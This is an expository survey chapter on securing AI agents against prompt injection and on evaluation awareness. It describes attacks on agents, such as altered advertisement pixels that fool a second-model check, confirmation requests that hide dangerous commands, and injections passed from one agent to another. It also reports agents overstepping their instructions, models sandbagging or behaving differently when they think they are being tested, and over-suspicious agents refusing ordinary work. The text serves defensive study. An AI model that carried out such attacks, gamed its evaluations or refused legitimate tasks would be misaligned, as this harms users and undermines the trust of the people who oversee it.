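Agents make identity harder to manage because they act for people and pass work to one another. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists this as an open problem. Common login standards assume predictable software and a single authenticated party, either a person or a fixed machine identity.

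### Testing a claim against something else

A check is worth making if its result depends on whether the claim is true. Bayes' theorem gives its value:

odds after the check = odds before × P(passes | claim is true) / P(passes | claim is false)

Suppose an email says that a department head has approved a refund, and the agent looks for the approval in the accounts system. If genuine approvals appear there 95% of the time and invented ones 1% of the time, finding the approval multiplies the odds that it is genuine by 95. If the attacker can write to the accounts system, both probabilities are close to 1, so finding the approval barely changes the odds.

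Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, showed how an attacker can defeat checks that look independent. Their agent operates a web browser by using a vision model to find buttons on the screen. An advertisement can contain a fake cookie notice whose button leads to the attacker's site. One check compares the vision model's answer with the page's code, and another asks a second model whether the answer matches the screenshot and the instruction.

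The researchers defeated the comparison with the code by building the fake notice into the advertisement's code as well. To defeat the second model, they altered the advertisement's pixels so that the first model's answer matched what the second expected. Both checks relied on evidence from a page that the attacker had partly written.

### Asking the user

Asking the user gets an answer from outside the agent's context. In the forged-message case, the user knows that she never asked her assistant to send the notes to anyone, so a request for confirmation could stop the leak if it describes the action accurately and she reads it.

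The agent often writes the description of the act that the user is asked to approve. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) discusses Lies-in-the-Loop, an attack in which someone who has gained control of a coding agent uses it to mislead the user. The confirmation request may give a harmless summary of a dangerous command, or contain so much padding that the command scrolls out of view. The user is then contained in a second fabrication, and her approval seems to authorise the act. A deceived agent could also misdescribe an act without any such trick, by repeating the false account it accepted.

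Weng's remedy, "consent integrity", resembles the separate display on a hardware cryptocurrency wallet. A program outside the agent intercepts the real action and describes it to the user through a channel the agent cannot alter. The user's approval applies to a cryptographic fingerprint of that exact action, so the agent cannot substitute another after approval. If the program cannot interpret the action, it reports this to the user.

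Weng built the parts that interpret actions and tie approvals to them, but assumed that the protected channel existed and that every action was intercepted. The prototype allowed, without a warning, 10.0% of 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary programs. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal commands as impossible to inspect. A user who had to approve nearly nine in ten ordinary commands would soon stop reading them.

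According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run individual commands. Most of these commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they seem to pay more attention when they are deciding about the whole task.

Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one confirmation request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

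The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. On the other hand, nobody had disguised the command, which may have made it easier to notice. The result also weakens the comparison with the drive-through worker, who receives a single strange request rather than one mixed in with dozens of routine ones.

### A checker that does not read the story

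Auto mode, Anthropic's alternative to constant confirmation, uses a second model to review actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. If text in a file persuades the agent to post passwords to a website, the reviewer receives a proposed action that the user never requested, without the text that prompted it. Software outside the agent allows some low-risk actions without review.

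The reviewer first makes a quick decision about each remaining action, then reasons at length only about those it would block. In an early evaluation, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. They missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user's request to "clean up" some work does not authorise an agent to overwrite the work's history. Hiding tool results can also leave the reviewer unable to tell whether the agent looked up a job's identifier or invented it.

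Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, then made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so this test shows little about how much the reviewer added. The company had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, not against auto mode.

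Anthropic has a stake in the results. Weng cites an independent test in which an earlier version of auto mode missed many risky actions, especially when it was unclear how much the user had permitted. On later attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer.

### Designs that assume the agent can be deceived

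All of these checks depend on someone or something noticing a problem. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of building agents based instead on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker may still do |
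|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | As the user, request any action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The agent chooses its actions before it reads outside data | Change what an action contains, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Separate models each read one document and return a restricted answer | Get a document wrongly classified |
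| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside data without tools | Make the extracted information wrong |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that software runs | Make the extracted information wrong |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps taken before the removal |

Each pattern limits the agent's usefulness. An action selector could run a customer service desk with a few standard replies, but it could not organise a trip. Schneier on Security recommends a similar limit for a drive-through model, which would handle food orders and refer everything else to a manager.

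### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the fourth and fifth patterns with labels on data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it as an improvement on the dual-LLM pattern, which he had proposed two years earlier. CaMeL works in five steps:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any outside data.
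2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables whose contents the privileged model never reads.
3. If the plan needs information from an email or document, a quarantined model reads the text and returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
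5. Before each tool call, a policy written in advance examines the tool, the values passed to it and their labels. The interpreter then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that separating the two models protects the choice of actions, while the labels and policies protect the data those actions use. A text that takes over the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable and cannot pass instructions to the privileged model.

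### One injection, followed through the system

Take a variation on Willison's example. A user tells her assistant to send Bob the notes of a confidential meeting, says that Bob's address is in the latest email, and asks for a summary of that email. The privileged model writes something like this:

```
email   = get_latest_email()
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's address", email)
notes   = get_file("Meeting notes")
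send_email(to=address, attachment=notes)
show_user(ask_reader("Summarise this", email))
```

The latest email comes from an attacker, and its text completely deceives the quarantined model, here called the reader. What happens next depends on what the attacker tries to change:

| What the injected text attempts | Result |
|---|---|
| To have the user's passwords sent as well | The plan has no such step and the reader has no tools, so nothing happens |
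| To replace Bob's address with the attacker's | The reader returns the false address, but its label shows that it came from an email. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user |
| To make the summary say that Bob has moved to a new office and wants a paper copy sent there | The user reads the false summary |

The plan stops the attempt to steal the passwords even though the reader is deceived. The policy stops the changed address, but if it does so by asking the user, it works only if she reads the address carefully. Nothing in CaMeL stops the false summary. The user is now the contained party, and she can put the notes in the post herself. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives an example of this problem, in which an agent repeats a hidden instruction in its summary of a document. It suggests scanning outputs before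 users see them, but this brings back the weaknesses of text-based detectors.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally why a dual-LLM agent needs labels as well as separate models. If the agent's plan is fixed, an injection cannot add an action. But if the plan includes having the reader model draft a reply from both confidential notes and a stranger's email, an injection in the email can make the model quote the notes in the reply, which the agent then sends. Labels expose the problem because the reply inherits the restrictions on the notes.

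### Results and cost

The main evidence on CaMeL comes from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks used in many of the experiments described earlier. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL originally eliminated nearly all attacks with comparable performance on users' tasks. Tallam and Miller give an early completion rate of 67%. Two later groups ran CaMeL themselves and found a larger loss of task performance.

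*SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run on the full benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) compares CaMeL with its policies on and off, using the benchmark's 16 banking tasks with three attempts at each. Some of that paper's runs under attack did not finish, so the table counts only those that did.

| Run of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
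|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark (*SecureClaw*) | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, policies on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, policies off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 (71%) |

The fixed plan provided most of the protection in the banking tests. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Turning on the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but roughly halved the number of completed tasks. Because there were only 16 tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by about 20 to 27 percentage points either way.

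Both groups were also promoting their own systems, and CaMeL's performance depends on the policies and on how researchers connect it to the benchmark. Even so, several systems show the same pattern. Garby and colleagues cite results on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks in which TypeGuard, another secure agent, completed 15 of 21 tasks with similar policies switched off and 8 with them on.

Running two models also takes time and money, and somebody has to write and maintain a policy for every tool. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this policy burden in a passage Willison quotes, and it also warns that frequent requests for approval tire users.

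### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels come from information-flow control, a much older branch of computer security that tracks who may read data (confidentiality) and whether an untrusted source could have influenced it (integrity). Secret data must not reach people who aren't allowed to read it, and untrusted data must not influence actions that require trusted input.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES on these rules at Microsoft. In the simplest version, each piece of data i has a label ℓᵢ with two parts, public or secret and trusted or untrusted. The label of everything the planning model has read is

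L = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

The symbol ⊔ combines labels by keeping the more restrictive value of each part. One untrusted email therefore makes the whole context untrusted, even if the other 99 emails came from colleagues. *SPA* (2026) explains that before every tool call, FIDES checks the context's label and the labels of the values passed to the tool against the tool's policy.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a typical pair of policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if its context is trusted. It may send data out if its context is trusted or if the recipients already have permission to read the data. An attacker's email can still influence which actions the agent attempts, but the software then blocks any consequential ones.

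A single web search would soon disable such an agent, so FIDES can hide a tool's result in a variable instead of adding it to the context. A quarantined model can later answer a restricted question about the hidden text. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES chooses its actions one at a time. With suitable policies, it stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o1 model and the same kind of enforcement, it completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner.

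Restricted answers protect against commands but not against lies. FIDES has an optional rule that lets a yes-or-no answer through on the grounds that one bit can have little influence. But if the question is whether the department head approved a refund, one bit is enough to convey a false approval. Garby and colleagues point out that nobody reviewing a single run can tell a harmless exception of this kind from a leak.

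They also found gaps in CaMeL's own tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if the customer's secret balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so CaMeL never labels the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. An outsider cannot normally add such a step to the plan, but the guarantee still depends on carefully written software. Garby and colleagues built an interpreter with machine-checked proofs that rule out this type of leak.

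### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the design of a whole product, without labels on individual pieces of data. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
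- C: it changes things or communicates with outsiders.

An email assistant normally needs to read untrusted messages (A), access private data (B) and send messages (C). A developer can remove A by letting it read only messages from trusted senders, remove B by running it with no private data, or limit C by allowing new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The browser agents in the BioShocking attack had all three properties, since they read an attacker's page while signed in to the user's accounts and could send text back. If the game had run in a logged-out browser, the agents would have had nothing to steal from the repository, even if they had fully accepted the game.

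Meta permits an agent with all three properties if a person supervises it, but warns that users may approve a warning without reading it. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that some forms of human approval may create an "illusion of oversight". The experiment with the 1,053 testers suggests that the exception for supervised agents could undo much of the rule's protection. Meta does not claim that the rule prevents lesser harms, such as false information in an agent's answer.

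### Tasks that outsiders define

A fixed plan is most useful when the user can say in advance what should happen, but some users ask an agent to do whatever a document or web page requires. For example, one AgentDojo task is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In tests by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's privileged model handled this task by writing a program with a branch for every available tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. This fixed plan allowed almost anything, and an injection succeeded when CaMeL's policies were off.

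Another task asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker replaces the bill. Both successful attacks in 1,296 attempts on Garby and colleagues' own agent worked this way. CaMeL's designers excluded the same case from the threats their system addresses. The user has authorised the agent to pay what the file specifies, so only judging whether the bill is genuine, or banning such payments, could prevent the loss. The puzzle in the BioShocking attack raises the same problem, because the user asked the agent to follow a stranger's game.

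Agents that operate a screen need much more complex plans. Foerster and colleagues had a model write complete plans before it saw the screen, including branches for pop-ups and failed clicks. The plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance on a benchmark of computer tasks. The fake cookie notice could still steer it, because its plan already included a branch for clicking away a notice.

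A guarantee that holds for one agent may also not hold when several work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no additional policies. The first coordinated the work, the second read a database of job applicants, and the third sent messages. The database contained an attacker's instruction, which the first two agents safely handled as untrusted data. The coordinator then included it in its request to the third agent, which treated that request as coming from its user. The third agent added a step to its plan that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

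Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so the data keep their labels. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and never with the new method. However, an attack built to exploit the gap did succeed when each agent was protected separately.

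### When the principal lies

All of these designs depend on trusting somebody. Costa and colleagues state that they trust the user's messages. Tallam and Miller list the same assumption as a weakness of CaMeL and propose screening the first message for suspicious links and phrases that try to cancel earlier instructions. This screening could miss a user who calmly makes up an auditor, because that deception needs neither.

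CaMeL can still protect the notes from her if the company, not the user, controls the policy. If the company labels the notes staff-only and doesn't let users make exceptions, the interpreter will block any attempt to send the notes outside, whatever reason she gives. If users can approve exceptions, however, she can approve the transfer herself. Auto mode has a similar limit. Anthropic designed its reviewer never to approve certain data transfers, but a user may be able to switch to another mode and approve the transfer there.

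Such a rule works only where the company can forbid the act for every purpose. The operators of the espionage campaign described earlier asked for network scans and password tests, which honest security firms also need. CaMeL would have carried out their plan and protected it from interference by third parties.

For such work, someone other than the requester has to confirm the purpose. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example from ordinary security work, a rule that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without the incident response team's approval. Their system checks the plan before any tool runs and rejects it if the approval step is missing. A comparable rule for penetration tests would require the consent of the organisation under test, obtained through a contact that the user did not supply.

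## Real situations mistaken for tests, stories or attacks

An agent can also err by trusting too little. It may take real events for pretence, like a traveller who smiles and walks past a real beating, thinking it is staged. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test system may delete a customer's records. It may also suspect a deception where there is none, and refuse to process an ordinary invoice because the wording resembles a prompt injection.

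### Benign fabrications and safety tests

Some suspicion is justified, because researchers do deceive models. Goffman's benign fabrications include experimental hoaxes, in which researchers hide a study's purpose from its participants. They also include tests of loyalty or competence, in which someone secretly sets up a situation to see how a person behaves. An employer might leave cash on a desk to see whether a new clerk is honest. The test works only if the clerk thinks somebody forgot the money, since even a thief would leave it alone if he knew about the test.

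Many safety evaluations have this form. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes simulated research tasks that give a model a chance to sabotage the work. The evaluators are the operatives and the model is the contained party. The fabrication is benign in Goffman's sense, since no real research is at risk and the model, as far as anyone knows, comes to no great harm. If the evaluators announced the test, it would become a keying, like a school exam. They could still measure the model's ability, but they would learn much less about what it does when it thinks the work is real.

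Such hoaxes may have side effects. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, describe the concern that deceived participants become suspicious and second-guess the experimenters, which distorts the behaviour under study. Someone who has learned that psychologists lie may look for a trick in an honest experiment. Published accounts of AI tests may end up in training data, and models could learn a similar suspicion from them.

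Medical educators also stage situations. *Simulation-based education* discusses unannounced exercises in real workplaces, which can leave staff feeling deceived because nobody asked for their consent. *Simulated consultations*, which draws on *Frame Analysis* to study consultations with actors playing patients, identifies a tension between standardisation and realism. To give every candidate the same test, the actor would have to recite a script mechanically. AI evaluators face the same tension, because a fixed set of prompts makes models easy to compare but may be easy to recognise as a test.

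### How accurately models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Researchers can ask the model directly, search its written reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested, or look for a signal in its hidden states. These methods give very different results.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked directly. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and had 12 models classify them. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript τ, for example whether the conversation served a practical purpose or measured performance. Its score for the transcript was

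P(eval)(τ) = (1/K) Σₖ vₖ

where K is the number of questions, and vₖ is 1 if answer k points to an evaluation and 0 if it points to real use. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well on one model could perform near chance on another.

They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each closed model family, the newest model tested did best.

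A model can rank transcripts well and still mistake many real ones for tests. In a side experiment by Li and colleagues, six models labelled real coding sessions as tests about half the time. The rate was 41% when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the assistant's side of the session, 53% for GPT models and 60% for Gemini models. Most of this difference came from the style of the replies, which is no evidence of whether the user was real. The questions may also have inflated these rates by mentioning evaluation. AUROC is less sensitive to this inflation because it measures ranking, which doesn't change when every score rises equally.

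Whether a transcript counts as a test can depend on whether the question is about its origin or its purpose. On sets of coding problems and professional tasks, GPT-5.4 usually answered that the transcripts came from an evaluation, but hardly ever that their purpose was to measure performance. Both answers make some sense if a benchmark reuses practical work, since the test is then a layer around a task that somebody might really need done.

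### What models say without being asked

Some models rarely mention tests unprompted. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open-weight models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and collected three answers to each. They used another model to check the answers for signs of evaluation awareness. At least 93.9% of each model's answers had none, and nearly all the rest had only weak or ambiguous signs. Clear signs appeared in at most 0.2% of answers.

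In every model, a probe on the hidden states could separate the benchmark's prompts from real users' chats, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the strength of this signal on a particular prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. The prompts and chats also differ in topic and style, so the probe may have responded partly to those differences. When Heidari and colleagues pushed hidden states in the "evaluation" direction, models mentioned tests more often, so this direction can at least influence what they write.

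Rates are much higher for some frontier models in tests designed to reveal misconduct. In figures that Li and colleagues collected, Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of runs involving scheming (covertly pursuing a goal). *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) adds that this model often understood exactly what such a test was for. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the models.

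Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues report that models that do not write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but do not obviously behave as if they were unaware. Researchers also cannot always read a model's reasoning. *Propensity Inference* (2026) analysed only Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models because many other models' reasoning was unavailable or only summarised. Internal recognition of tests may also increase with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that it followed a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

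### How suspicion changes behaviour

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned a test tended to refuse more requests and receive higher safety scores. This correlation may not be causal, because a blatantly harmful request might prompt both the remark and the refusal. The paper also cites stronger evidence from Abdelnabi and Salem, who altered models' internal representations of being tested and found that this changed how often the models complied with harmful requests.

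Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is testing it, or badly because it thinks a simulated action has no consequences. In tests of ability, it may deliberately underperform or cheat. Evaluators therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness just by assuming that a model will be somewhat less safe in real use.

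Outside a test, an agent that mistakenly believes nothing is real could do direct harm, as when the browser agents treated real credentials as pieces in a game. But it is unclear how often such a belief causes misconduct, since mentioning a sandbox had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4 in Mouzouni's coding experiment.

### Front stage and back stage

Goffman's earlier book *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959) compares social life to theatre. People perform for an audience on the front stage and drop the performance backstage. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) applied this idea to language models. In each of 100 sessions, four agents running on GPT-5.2 debated for ten rounds whether AI is conscious. Their system prompt included a notice about who, if anyone, was watching. The notice had five versions, each used in 20 sessions.

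The main measure was the type–token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The table gives its average rise from the first round to the last.

| What the notice told the agents | Rise in word variety | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating them | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
| Unnamed observers are doing so | 24.2% | 1,208 characters |
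| An automated AI system is doing so, with no humans observing | 22.2% | 1,201 characters |
| Nobody is monitoring them | 20.6% | 1,198 characters |
| Researchers are the audience but are not monitoring them | 17.7% | 1,239 characters |

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo conclude that models adapt to observation and respond more strongly to human observers than to automated ones, but their results support a weaker claim. Word variety differed across the five conditions overall (p = 0.031), but after correction for multiple comparisons, only the conditions in the first and last rows differed significantly from each other. The differences between monitored and unmonitored agents, and between human and automated observers, could be due to chance. The audience notice clearly lengthened messages, but only by about 3%.

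A repeat run adds less support than it appears to. It covered four of the conditions, and in three of them the average matched the first run to one decimal place. Sessions varied enough that two independent runs of 20 would typically differ by one or two percentage points, so these runs may not have been fully independent.

The study used one model and one topic, and the topic may have encouraged the agents to think about how they appeared. Word variety is also a weak indicator of safety. The agents did not have to detect a test, because the notice described their situation to them. In that notice, the researchers falsely told one group that nobody was recording, but they recorded and analysed every session. That group's sessions were an experimental hoax in the sense of *Frame Analysis*, although the study used only Goffman's earlier theory.

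### When the same skill protects agents and spoils tests

An agent that is good at recognising staged situations is harder for an attacker to fool with an invented security test. It is also harder for an evaluator to fool with a simulated office, so evaluators learn less about how the agent behaves in real work.

The two skills may not overlap completely. Tidy prompts or an implausible task can reveal a test, whereas an injection can often be identified by its source. None of these studies measured whether improving one skill improves the other. The overlap is probably greatest when an attacker stages a whole situation, as the espionage group did by posing as security testers.

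One response is to make tests more realistic. Williams and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using real conversations with models from the same family. A harder problem, according to the UK case study, is that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to models. A model that knew what work it usually did could reasonably suspect a test in such cases, however convincing the details were.

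Sufficiently realistic tests solve the problem without removing the model's suspicion. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about genuine and invented approvals applies here too. If a test and a real task give a model exactly the same evidence, it must behave the same way in both, at least on average. A model that suspects every task equally would therefore still produce informative test results.

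Another response is to train models to act as if the situation were real, even when they suspect it isn't. In its constitution for Claude, for example, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it is being tested. The reasoning is that a model that mistakes a real database for a test could destroy somebody's data, whereas treating a test as real usually does little harm.

This rule has to apply to the consequences of an agent's actions, not to the claims it receives. An agent that accepted every claim as real would pay the refund authorised by the forged approval. An agent should assume that money it sends will reach somebody, but still doubt that the department head agreed to send it. Under this rule, the browser agents could have kept treating the puzzle as a game and still declined to copy the credentials.

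Checking that the training worked is difficult because the model might recognise the tests. Researchers can partly address this by suppressing the model's internal signal of being tested and seeing whether its behaviour changes. But this requires access to the model's internals and can damage the model. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering along the evaluation direction sometimes made Qwen3-32B return empty answers.

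### False alarms

Excessive suspicion of attacks has a cost that simple arithmetic makes clear. Suppose one web page in 10,000 carries an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless pages. Over a million pages, the results would be:

| | Pages with an attack | Harmless pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
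| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real, because attacks are rare. On a benchmark where half the pages carried attacks, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real, so a good benchmark result can hide the problem. If one page in 100,000 carried an attack, as the web scan described earlier suggests, only about 0.1% of its alarms would be real. At the original rate of one attack in 10,000 pages, the detector could flag no more than about one harmless page in 10,500 if half its alarms were to be real.

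An alarm still raises the probability of an attack from 0.01% to 0.9%. That may justify a minor precaution, such as reading the page without access to private data, but seldom justifies abandoning the task. Attackers choose their targets, so an agent that reads a well-known company's email may face a much higher rate of attacks, and a larger share of its alarms would be real.

The same calculation applies when an agent suspects a test. Suppose one in 1,000 of its tasks is a test, and it labels 90% of tests and half of real tasks as tests. When it labels a task as a test, it will be right less than 0.2% of the time. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, but a widely used agent presumably does far more real work than evaluation. Before release the proportions may be reversed, and a model cannot easily tell which period it is in.

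Defences that have been measured also disrupt legitimate work. Anthropic's auto mode uses a reviewer to block actions that exceed the agent's instructions. If one action in 10,000 did so, only about 2% of the reviewer's blocks would be correct at its early error rates. Stricter designs can disrupt more. CaMeL's security policies, for example, roughly halved the number of banking tasks it completed when nobody was attacking.

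False alarms can also serve an attacker. Davis mentions letter bombs as an example of how a few hostile acts can undermine trust in a whole system, in that case the post. Someone who wanted to stop an agent from working could send it many messages that resembled injections, even if it obeyed none of them. The agent might refuse to read its mail, or its owner might get tired of the warnings and turn the detector off.
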